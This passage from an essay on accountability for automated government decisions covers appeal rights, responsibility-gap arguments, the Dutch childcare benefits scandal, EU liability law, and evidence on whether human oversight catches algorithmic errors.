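Michigan's claimants could at least bring new evidence to a hearing, which South Africa's rules for the Social Relief of Distress grant did not allow. The grant pays 370 rand (about $23) a month to about 8 million adults with little or no income. People apply online, and every month software checks government databases and their bank accounts. The bank check counts any deposit as income, including a loan or money held for a relative, and a total above 624 rand disqualifies the applicant. Rejected applicants could appeal online but could not submit information missing from their original application.

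In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, the High Court (Twala, 2025) declared the bank checks, the database checks and the online-only application unconstitutional. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, and the judge called it absurd to make applicants responsible for keeping the government's records up to date. He concluded that officials persisted with the checks to reduce the number of people paid. The state had already conceded that the appeal procedure was too narrow. To fix it, the judge struck the word "not" from the rule that applicants "may not" submit new evidence.

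The government took the case to the Supreme Court of Appeal, which heard it on 25 August 2026. Its lawyers argued that people whom the databases wrongly excluded could appeal and have their information corrected. They said that requiring human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis" because some 15 million people were on the system (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). Counsel for the applicants replied that there were a million appeals a month and that 99% of them failed (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). He also cited an estimate that the databases wrongly exclude as many as a third of applicants.

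The court had still not given judgment on 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). South African law ordinarily suspends an order during an appeal, so the delay benefits the government but not rejected applicants.

The rate of successful appeals is informative only if the people hearing appeals can get information the software did not have. Agencies like to cite a low rate as evidence that their decisions are sound, but it can also mean that the appeal repeats the original check, as South Africa's rules practically guaranteed. Michigan's hearings included a review of evidence, and the agency lost nearly all of them.

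The warning about paralysis is serious, because no agency could hold a million proper hearings a month. But the number of appeals depends partly on the number of mistakes. Counting only regular income, as the High Court ordered, would prevent many wrongful refusals without the need for an appeal.

### Errors that nobody appeals

In the earlier example, the agency's first scoring system flagged 5,000 claimants, 4,000 of them wrongly. If the agency treated every flag as a finding of fraud, and one in ten of the wrongly flagged claimants appealed and won, it would reverse 400 findings and leave 3,600 errors in place. If it measured its error rate by the appeals it lost, it would get 8%, when the true rate is 80%.

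Michigan's real figures are similar. Appeals resolved 4,955 of the fraud cases from those two years, about 7% of the total. Most of the rest were wrong too, but they stood until the agency reviewed them. The people who appeal are also unlikely to be a random sample. They have to receive the notice, understand it and have the time to appeal or the money for a lawyer, so uncorrected errors probably fall most heavily on those with the least money.

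Winning an appeal also leaves the system unchanged. An agency can concede to each person who appeals and keep collecting from everyone else, and it need not change its method unless it loses in a higher court. The Australian government did much the same when it accepted tribunal rulings against Robodebt but kept averaging incomes.

Collective challenges can help the other 3,600. The most useful one in Michigan was a federal lawsuit, less publicised than Bauserman's. In January 2017 a judge approved an agreement under which the state stopped all collection from people with fraud findings from the MiDAS period until staff had reviewed each case and sent a new notice (Associated Press, 2017). This suspended the penalty for everyone, including people who had never heard of the lawsuit, and left the agency to justify each finding. Bauserman's class action brought compensation and a precedent,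 but one of its three named claimants, Karl Williams, dropped out because he had missed a six-month deadline. The South African organisations sued in the public interest and asked the court to change the rules for all applicants. If they win, people who have never appealed will benefit, though the judgment will not decide whether any one of them qualifies.

Collective cases are slow and depend on organisations willing to pay for them. They work best against an error that affects everyone, such as averaging. If a bank records one customer's debts wrongly, she needs an individual appeal. Collective cases and individual appeals are most effective together, when a successful individual appeal obliges the agency to look for the same mistake in its other cases.

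### Appeal rights in American states

Several American states have begun to give people a statutory right to challenge automated decisions, mostly those made by companies. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the most ambitious. If an organisation used AI to refuse someone a job, a loan or a home, the act required it to state its main reasons, let the person correct wrong data, and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. After industry objections, the legislature postponed the start to June 2026, then replaced the act before it took effect. The new law, due to take effect in January 2027, is narrower but keeps a right to correct data and ask for human review.

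Minnesota's privacy law, in force since July 2025, lets people question the result of profiling that led to an important decision. They can learn the reason for the result, see the data used and, where feasible, find out how to get a different decision in future. If the data were wrong, they can have the decision re-evaluated. The law therefore combines recourse with a limited right to contest. The right to a re-evaluation would help someone whose debts a lender had recorded incorrectly, but not someone whose data are accurate and who has other evidence that the decision is wrong.

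California's rules on automated decisions, which companies must follow from January 2027, generally let people opt out of having software make significant decisions about them. A company need not offer an opt-out if it provides an appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision.

Neither Minnesota's law nor California's rules bind state agencies. If an unemployment agency accuses someone of fraud, that person must still rely on the state's benefits law and the constitutional right to due process, as Bauserman did.

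## Who is responsible when a scoring system does wrong

Bauserman's lawsuit forced Michigan to pay compensation, but a state can pay without anyone deciding who was at fault. The candidates included the programmers of MiDAS, the managers who let it issue findings without staff, and the officials who watched the agency lose nearly all its appeals. Some philosophers argue that when a system learns from data, it may cause a wrong for which it would be unfair to hold any person responsible. They call this a responsibility gap.

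### Matthias's argument

In 2004, Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, gave the argument its standard form. It has four premises:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody meets this condition. The operator does if the machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer does if it doesn't.
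3. A learning machine changes its own rules as it works, or stores what it has learned in a form nobody can read. Neither its manufacturer nor its operator can then predict or control what it does.
4. The machine itself cannot be responsible.

It follows that nobody is responsible. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and she misses an important meeting. The operator gave no wrong command, and the manufacturer could not have known how the lift would adapt to that building. Matthias thinks we will not give such machines up, because simpler programs can't do their work, so we will have to deal with the gap in responsibility, both morally and legally.

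Matthias hardly defends the last premise, but a handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), gives a reason for it. Being responsible means being a fitting target for praise, blame or punishment, and there is no point in directing these at something they cannot affect. Nobody seriously proposes punishing a fraud-scoring system, though the chapter leaves open whether machines might one day feel pain.

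The third premise doesn't cover Robodebt or The Hague's wage deductions, because Matthias exempts programs whose stored rules people can inspect and correct. It fits Rotterdam's model of 500 decision trees better, though the developers could test that model on past cases before officials relied on it. The argument is most persuasive for machines that learn by trial and error while in use, because they can't improve without making mistakes.

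The argument's weakest point is how much foresight its first premise requires. Matthias considers the reply that a manufacturer can predict a machine's behaviour statistically, and rejects it because a good average guarantees nothing about a particular lift. But averages matter a great deal to blame. A manufacturer who knows that one tin in a thousand is poisonous is still to blame, even without knowing which one. Similarly, the agency that flags 5,000 claimants knows that about 4,000 of the flags are wrong, even though it can't tell which. If it stopped benefits for all 5,000, it could hardly claim that the wrongs were unforeseeable.

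### Four kinds of gap

Matthias is mainly concerned with blame, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that other kinds of responsibility can be missing too. A culpability gap exists when something goes wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. A moral accountability gap exists when people can no longer explain their own actions to one another, such as when a doctor cannot tell a patient why the software suggested a diagnosis.

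Public officials owe an explanation to a forum, in Bovens's sense. A public accountability gap opens when their discretion passes to system designers, as Bovens and Zouridis described, and especially when those designers work for private companies that answer to no such forum. An active responsibility gap concerns future harm, which the people who build or run a system may not see as their job to prevent. Or they may know that it is their job but lack the training or courage to do it.

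All four gaps can arise without learning software, even in a bureaucracy with no computers. Distinguishing them is useful because they need different remedies. A readable model helps an official explain a decision to a claimant, but it doesn't change the mind of a manager who thinks wrongful accusations are someone else's responsibility.

### Objections to the gap

Most critics of Matthias accept that operators can't control each output, but deny that this excuses them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car during the seizure, but she is responsible for the injury because she knew a seizure was possible, weighed the risk and drove anyway. An organisation that deploys an unpredictable system is in the same position. A responsibility gap remains only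 if nobody could or should have foreseen that kind of harm.

This seems right, and it leaves little room for a gap in fraud detection, where the obvious danger is that the system will accuse innocent people. But taking a foreseen risk is not always wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a reply by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame. We accept this if the builders took every reasonable precaution, and Simpson and Müller would say the same of AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has yet settled what counts as reasonable care with AI. That may be true of self-driving cars, but for a benefits agency it is fairly clear that reasonable care means checking that the law allows the decision, finding out how often the score is wrong, and hearing the person before taking the money.

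In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard argues that moral responsibility is a flexible process that can include technological systems. We already respond to wrongdoing in many ways besides punishment, and some of these make sense for a machine, such as correcting whatever went wrong. This fairly describes what engineers do after a failure, but it offers less to a claimant who has lost her income, because a retrained model can't apologise to her or explain why nobody listened to her.

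Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that the problem is that too many people are responsible. He separates blame from answerability, the duty to account for one's conduct to those it has harmed. A person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if she did nothing wrong. A lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck deserves no blame, but it would be appalling if he told the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. By this test, developers, testers, regulators and users can all be answerable for the same driverless lorry accident. The test doesn't settle who should pay or resign, but under it an official can't refuse to account for a harm by blaming the computer.

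People can also accept responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens (2023) call this a "blank check" in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*. Before anyone switches on an autonomous robot, a person of sufficient standing publicly agrees to take the blame for whatever it does. They think this is fairer than looking for a culprit afterwards, and that it will make people hesitate before switching the robot on. They report Kiener's objection that a declaration cannot create blame where there is no fault. The objection matters less for public bodies than it seems, because parliamentary government already has a similar arrangement, in which a minister answers to parliament for what her department does, including things she never heard about.

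Another way to close the gap is to hold an institution responsible. A 2022 article summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute objects that the people who develop an AI system are not a proper group, since only their involvement with the same machine connects them. That is a good reason not to blame a loose collection of suppliers and engineers, but it does not apply to a tax office, which already had legal powers, a budget, a chain of command and duties to the public before it bought any software.

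In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher takes the unusual view that some responsibility gaps are welcome. When every option involves a serious wrong, it may be a relief to let a machine choose. This argument may hold for a hospital short of ventilators, but it doesn't apply to deciding whether a parent has filled in a form correctly, because that decision doesn't require choosing between serious wrongs.

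### Many hands and moral crumple zones

The political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). So many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. Thompson would judge each official on what that person did or failed to prevent, rather than blame whoever is at the top or blame everyone equally. He would accept ignorance or pressure as an excuse only if the official could not have avoided it. Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). She identified further obstacles to accountability, including the habits of treating bugs as inevitable and blaming the computer.

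The problem of many hands differs from a responsibility gap, in which even a perfect investigation would find nobody responsible. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* illustrates the difference with the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member was asleep when he should have closed the bow doors, nobody checked them, and the ship's designers had provided no warning light. Several people were at fault, and the difficulty was to work out how much of the fault belonged to each.

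An investigation can also blame the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the reputation of the technology and, in effect, of the people behind it. One example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and managers had kept the plant running for weeks despite problems with a filter. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but objects that the headlines left out the designers, managers and regulators.

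### The Dutch childcare allowance

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is often cited as a case of an algorithm ruining families, so it should be a good place to look for a responsibility gap. The Netherlands introduced its childcare allowance in 2005. The tax office paid it in advance, and parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves.

If parents could not prove they had paid their full share, the tax office decided they had been entitled to nothing. Suppose a year's care costs €13,000, of which the allowance covers €12,000, and a mother can prove only €900 of her own €1,000. Reducing the allowance in proportion to the missing €100 would mean reclaiming about €92, but the tax office would reclaim the whole €12,000.

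No single body created this rule. Parliament had passed a law that did not clearly impose it, but the tax office read the law as doing so. The social affairs ministry, which was responsible for the childcare legislation, left the practice in place. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld it for years. In October 2019 the court reversed its position and held that the law let the tax office take a parent's circumstances into account.

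Responsibility for the rule was therefore spread across several institutions, but any of them could have ended or softened the practice, so none can use the others as an excuse. Parliament could have amended the law, the ministry could have proposed an amendment, and the tax office could have read the law more generously, as the court eventually did.

### The risk model and the fraud teams

According to the University of Antwerp, the affair began with fraud cases around 2011 and 2012 in which people living abroad collected Dutch benefits. The press called them the "Bulgarian frauds". MPs accused the government of being soft, and in 2013 it set up a ministerial committee on fraud under the prime minister, Mark Rutte.

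In the same year, the tax office adopted a machine-learned "risk classification model" that scored applications for the allowance. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the model used whether an applicant was Dutch as an input and gave higher risk scores to people who were not. Officials investigated the applicants it selected and suspended their payments without access to the details behind the scores. The tax office also had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, so it had a reason to seize money whether or not the accusations were correct.

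This part of the scandal most resembles Matthias's lift. The model learned from experience, and no official could have predicted which families it would select. But somebody chose to give it people's nationality, and somebody else approved that choice or failed to check it. They could have foreseen, without any theory of machine learning, that a fraud model with this input might treat foreigners as suspects. At most, there was a culpability gap over the exact weight that nationality received in a particular case. Amnesty found that officials could not see why an application was rated risky. That is closer to a moral accountability gap, though an office that cannot explain its suspicions can still choose not to act on them.

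The model also played a smaller part in the harm than the usual account suggests. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) opens with Chermaine Leysner, whom the tax office ordered to repay her allowance going back to 2008. A copy of the article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, adds that she was a student with three young children and that the bill was over €100,000. Her ordeal lasted nine years. The first letter arrived in 2012, a year before the tax office adopted the model.

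In 2014 the tax office stopped payments to the best-known victims, a large group of parents, because its fraud team suspected the childcare agency they used, not because of a score. The National Ombudsman investigated the treatment of 232 of these families and in 2017 called it disproportionately harsh. Officials reportedly assumed that 80% of the parents in such groups were fraudulent, which is a claim of far higher precision than most scoring systems could support. Amnesty International describes the model as a small but important part of the affair.

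Most of the damage came after the selection. Amnesty International reports that parents had to send extra evidence, but when they asked what was missing or wrong, the tax office often didn't answer. Some had forgotten a signature or paid their contribution late. The office demanded repayment at once and in full, and it refused payment plans to people it had labelled as acting intentionally or with gross negligence. Parents lost their homes, and marriages broke down. A flawless model would not have prevented this, because under the all-or-nothing rule, a system that detected every missing signature would have ruined more families.

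Elish's concept needs some adjustment here, because the parents absorbed the blame and no junior official became the public face of the scandal. Some parents had to answer for the bookkeeping of childcare agencies they did not run.

### Who knew, and who answered

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, advised in a memo that the office had wronged the parents at the suspected agency and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. From at least 2017 onwards, therefore, the office cannot claim that nobody could have known. The memo also narrows the active responsibility gap, since it shows that one official recognised her duty and acted on it. The Robodebt Royal Commission found similar warnings in Australia.

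Parliament took longer to learn the facts than it should have. Two MPs, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, pursued the case for years with journalists from *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, while ministers gave incomplete answers. Parents who asked for their own files in 2019 received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. This public accountability gap resulted from deliberate secrecy rather than the complexity of a model.

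*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report published in December 2020, concluded that the legislature, the government and the courts had all violated basic principles of the rule of law. Menno Snel, the state secretary for finance, had resigned a year earlier, and the whole cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021.

The cabinet's resignation was a dramatic consequence by the standards of other scandals over automated decisions, but it was also a light one. The election was only two months away, and the cabinet stayed on as a caretaker. Rutte's party won, and he remained prime minister until 2024. The ministers accepted the open-ended responsibility that comes with their office, but a collective resignation treats a minister who ignored a warning the same as one who never received it. Thompson's question about what each minister had done or failed to prevent went largely unanswered.

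The judges had no comparable forum to answer to. In 2021 the Council of State acknowledged that it had kept to its strict approach for too long. Courts must be independent of politicians, so it is probably right that no minister could punish the judges for this. But it also meant that they faced no consequence beyond embarrassment, even though they accepted responsibility.

In 2020, the finance ministry itself reported the tax office to the police over possible discrimination and extortion by officials. A week before the cabinet resigned, prosecutors announced that they would not pursue the case. They had found no evidence that individual officials had committed extortion, and the tax office, as part of the state, was immune from prosecution. Under Dutch law, that immunity applies whether or not the state did wrong.

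In December 2021 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined the tax office €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data, including in the risk model. In April 2022 it added a €3.7 million fine for a blacklist of some 270,000 people whom officials had linked to possible fraud. These decisions put on record that the tax office had broken the law. The fines make less sense as punishment, because the finance ministry paid them with public money that went back to the treasury.

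In each of these cases, someone was responsible. Several bodies shared responsibility for the all-or-nothing rule. The tax office and its ministers were responsible for the use of nationality, the silence towards parents and the ignored memo, but the law and politics did little to hold them to account. The learning algorithm accounts for very little of the difficulty.

### Redress up to 2026

Compensating the parents has proved almost as hard as assigning blame. The government first offered each victim a flat €30,000, but Amnesty International objected that this took no account of individual circumstances or of the discrimination. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people close to the process, reported that the finance ministry had also wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie,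 hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about this, and the extra cases delayed help for real victims. The ministry will not reclaim the money.

Parents whose losses exceeded the flat sum can apply for more, directly to the government or through a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported in September that the foundation was settling about 300 claims a month. It would have to settle at least 675 a month for everyone entitled to extra compensation to receive an offer by the end of 2027. Sandra Palmen, the lawyer who wrote the memo, is the state secretary responsible for speeding up the process.

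In October the government proposed a law to define more clearly the steps, deadlines and support available to parents, as Enneking (2026) reported in *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*. The courts are also extending the state's responsibility. In a judgment published on 25 November, the District Court of The Hague held the state liable for harm suffered by the children of an affected parent, who had brought the case. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) asked about the judgment in a parliamentary question, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

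### What European liability law would add

Liability law avoids much of the philosophers' problem because it can make someone pay compensation without blaming anyone. In 2022, the European Commission proposed two measures to adapt liability law to AI.

The AI Liability Directive would have helped people sue over harm caused by someone's fault in developing or using an AI system. A court could have ordered the defendant to disclose evidence about a high-risk system. Under certain conditions, it could also have presumed that the defendant's fault caused the system's harmful output, unless the defendant proved otherwise. The harm did not have to be physical; the Commission gave the example of discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment. The directive would not have created a new right to compensation, and claimants would still have needed a claim under national law and proof of fault.

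Those rules could have helped someone wrongly refused a benefit because of an opaque score, since the agency holds all the evidence. They would have done little for the Dutch parents, because proving what an algorithm had caused was seldom their difficulty. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

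The other measure, the new Product Liability Directive, became law, and member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. If a case is too technically complex for the victim to prove the defect or its effect, a court can presume them. The manufacturer of Matthias's learning lift could no longer escape liability by showing that nobody could control what the lift learned, at least if it injured somebody.

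The executive on the 34th floor would still get no compensation for her missed meeting, because the directive covers only death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that people do not use for work. It does not cover purely financial losses, such as a wrongly refused benefit or a wrongful demand for repayment. Discrimination or a breach of privacy is not enough by itself to make a manufacturer liable.

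The directive allows one possible claim, because personal injury includes medically recognised harm to mental health. A claimant who became seriously depressed after a false accusation of fraud might sue the company that made the software. She would have to persuade a court that an inaccurate score made the software unsafe rather than merely ineffective, and that the score led to her illness even though an agency acted on it. If the agency had built the model itself, as public bodies sometimes do, the directive might not apply, because it covers products supplied or used in the course of a commercial activity, and looking for benefit fraud is not obviously one.

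A person wrongly refused a benefit must therefore rely mainly on national law, by appealing against the decision or suing the state for damages. The children in The Hague sued for damages. They did not have to prove that an algorithm was defective, and the court ruled almost six years after the cabinet resigned.

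## Whether a human in the process restores accountability

Laws and guidelines on scoring systems often try to settle in advance who will answer for a decision, by requiring a person to check the system's output. Human oversight means that this person has the authority and ability to overrule the system, so a clerk who merely posts the letter does not count. The argument for requiring it runs roughly like this:

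1. A person who checks a system's outputs will notice when one is wrong.
2. She is able and free to overrule it.
3. She will then answer for the result.
4. Somebody is therefore accountable for any decision that passes through her hands.

The argument fails if any of its three assumptions is false. For example, a reviewer who spots every mistake but is afraid to correct them protects nobody. The assumptions concern how people behave at work, so researchers can test them.

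### Following advice too readily

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's advice even when available information suggests it is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes two forms. A reviewer may overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, or act on a flag she had reason to doubt. The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, in which people ignore a system after seeing it make mistakes, even when it is more accurate than they are.

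Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in three Dutch experiments, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants judged teachers using a prediction, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other evidence. In the first two experiments, with 605 and 904 participants, people followed the algorithm no more than the expert. But in the second, participants also showed selective adherence, accepting advice more readily when it fit a stereotype. They were more inclined to believe a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert.

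The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither bias. It ran shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, that alertness may fade. The experiments also showed participants the conflicting evidence, whereas an official with a heavy caseload has to look for it.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers correct a system that discriminates (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). They first had 528 people do sums and play a game that measured how much of a loan each would repay, then trained models to predict the results. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" models left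 both out. Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well. About a third worked alone, a third saw a fair model's grades, and a third saw a generic model's grades with a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic models as often as the fair ones, despite the warning. Without a model, they favoured women. With a fair model this preference disappeared, and with a generic model they favoured men. The fair models did not remove their nationality bias. Even when a model graded one applicant two points higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Overseers can therefore ignore much of what a system recommends and still pass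 on its discrimination.

The payments rewarded choosing productive applicants rather than being fair, which may explain part of the result. But employers have similar priorities, and in follow-up interviews participants put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

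Other research has found far greater deference. HRD's *Is your AI hiring system making you racist?* describes a University of Washington experiment in which participants' choices mirrored those of a racially biased AI. TechRepublic gives the rate in its headline, *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. By contrast, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found people at the US Military Academy less prone to automation bias than the general public, and suggests that training can reduce the risk. But the two groups differ in many ways besides training, so the comparison cannot show that training made the difference. Because the results vary so much, it is not safe to assume how a particular office will treat a particular score.

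To notice an error, a reviewer also has to know what the right answer was. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that in hiring there may be no agreed answer. If software shortlists eight men and two women, whether that is a mistake depends on the definition of fairness, and it is unclear whether the reviewer should use the developer's definition or another one. A benefits official can identify errors more easily, because the law usually determines whether a claimant was overpaid.

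### The faulty scores in Allegheny County

The most encouraging evidence comes from real decisions. In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a score from 1 to 20 to help hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home was 18 or more, staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. A technical fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so staff saw incorrect scores for some families.

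De-Arteaga and colleagues used the fault to study 11,802 reports, comparing the scores that staff saw with those the model should have produced. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but about 30% of the others. Staff seem to have been right to do so, because the social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

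Staff were less good at catching scores that were too high. They clearly investigated fewer of the overestimated cases only in the highest band, where dropping a case needed a supervisor's approval. They dropped 34% of all cases in that band and 43% of those the fault had wrongly put there. This is a modest improvement on obeying the score, but a family whose score was too high still had a better than even chance of being investigated.

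The test was also unusually easy because the scoring errors came from wrong input data, and the staff could see the correct data in another system. The study does not show that they could have recognised wrong scores based on accurate records. Correcting individual cases also did not lead them to the cause of the errors. De-Arteaga and colleagues think staff might have found the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score, though they might also have trusted the display and stopped checking the records.

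### Overruling the computer in Poland

In 2014, Polish job centres began using software to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. A counsellor interviewed each person and entered answers to 16 questions. The software took another eight answers from existing records, added up the points and proposed a profile. About a third of people were placed in the third profile, which shut them out of most job programmes. They had no right of appeal. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* adds that they could not demand human intervention either, although a human had conducted the interview.

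Counsellors could change the proposed profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that 49.3% of them did so at least once, but that they changed only 0.58% of profiles overall. That share later remained below 4%. A low rate of overruling does not by itself prove that people defer too much, because a very good system would seldom need correcting. But GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that 44% of job centre staff told an official evaluation that the tool was useless in their daily work. Staff who thought so were probably not accepting its results out of trust.

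A counsellor who changed a profile had to write a justification, and the software warned her that it recorded every change. Accepting the proposed profile required no explanation. Counsellors also had little time. In 2014 each was responsible for 234 unemployed people on average, and that December the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) attributes the reluctance to overrule partly to policy and to how the offices were organised. This differs from automation bias, and officials who already know that the system is wrong do not need training on its limitations.

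Counsellors had more influence than the 0.58% figure suggests, but nobody could see them use it. The list of reasons for difficulty in finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor entered "too much competition" for homeless people. Some counsellors made sure that a person ended up in the third profile whatever the automatic score would have been. The unemployed person could not see which answers the counsellor had chosen. Counsellors can use such discretion out of kindness or prejudice, and an override log does not record either use.

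### Answering for agreement

Polish counsellors had to justify changes, which made them accountable in a sense, but only for disagreeing with the computer. *Reason giving without reasoners* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025) describes a similar plan in Nevada for appeals over unemployment benefits. AI would draft a ruling from the hearing transcript and documents, and a human referee would review it. The referee would sign the draft or, if they disagreed, revise it, and the department would look into the discrepancy. The aim was to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes.

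It makes sense to investigate cases where a referee disagrees with the software, because they may reveal faults in it. But if nobody examines the cases where they agree, a referee can avoid questions by always agreeing. *Computer Says No* (2021) cites research showing that people who feel accountable for a decision examine it more thoroughly and are less prone to automation bias. For accountability to have this effect, referees have to expect questions whether or not they agree with the software.

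Accountability in Bovens's sense also requires the overseer to explain and justify the decision. A Dutch tax official who had to defend a suspension triggered by the risk model, for example, could have said only that the computer had selected the family. Such an overseer can take the blame, becoming what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, but she can do little to explain or justify the decision.

### Green's case against oversight rules

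*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills and other official documents that call for human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Some restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, others stress that officials may depart from the algorithm, and the strictest require human involvement to be "meaningful". According to Green, most of the evidence suggests that people cannot reliably do what any of these rules require.

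Green also argues that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. A legislature worried about an unreliable algorithm might ban it or demand improvements. If it requires a human reviewer instead, the agency can use the algorithm unchanged, the public feels safer, and the vendor and the agency's managers can blame the reviewer for whatever goes wrong.

Michigan's unemployment agency reversed 85% of the fraud findings that its MiDAS system had made alone and roughly 44% of those involving staff. If the two sets of cases were comparable, staff involvement reduced errors considerably. But a law that required only staff involvement would have allowed a process that was wrong almost half the time.

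A person who checks one output at a time also can't see how the designers set up the system. Poland's labour ministry tuned its formula to sort unemployed people into profiles in fixed proportions. It later quietly changed those proportions, which affected the classification of hundreds of thousands of people. No counsellor could have discovered this from an interview or corrected it by changing one person's profile.

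Green would keep human oversight but stop treating it as enough. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate at all. It would also need evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves officials' decisions. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

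The proposal puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants the system, as Wang and colleagues do for predictive scores. It does not depend on Green's bleak reading of the evidence. Even if oversight works in some offices, as it partly did in Allegheny County, an agency should have to show that it works in its own. It could give caseworkers realistic fictional files, some with deliberately wrong scores, and count how many they correct. The main difficulty is that people in a trial know someone is watching and usually have time to think. Good results in the spring would be weak evidence of how well oversight worked in an office where each counsellor later had 234 clients, so the agency would have to repeat the test under ordinary conditions.

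### When oversight has helped

De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why the Allegheny staff did well, but they suggest several likely reasons. The staff heard the original call and could consult the county's records, so they had information besides the score, and they had time to look at it. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New recruits who have always worked with a score may never acquire that skill, so oversight that works in the first year could get worse even if the rules stay the same.

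In the riskiest cases, the staff needed a supervisor's approval to disagree, but they could get it by persuading a colleague who knew the work. That requirement seems to discourage people less than a warning that a ministry is recording every departure from the computer's advice. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

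An agency can also withhold the score from the person who decides, as DWP does with requests for Universal Credit advances. Officials cannot defer to a number they never see, though the model still determines whose requests they examine. This works for decisions an official can make from the file, such as whether someone qualifies for a payment, but less well where the score is supposed to add information the official could not work out, as in Allegheny County.

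These conditions cost money, and agencies often buy scoring systems to save it. But an agency can allow more time for review and still keep some of the savings. If Nevada's referees spent half an hour on each ruling instead of five minutes, 1,000 rulings would take 500 hours rather than about 83. The old procedure took 3,000 hours, so the state would still save five-sixths of the referees' time, and a referee could at least check the draft against the main documents.

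### A right to a human decision

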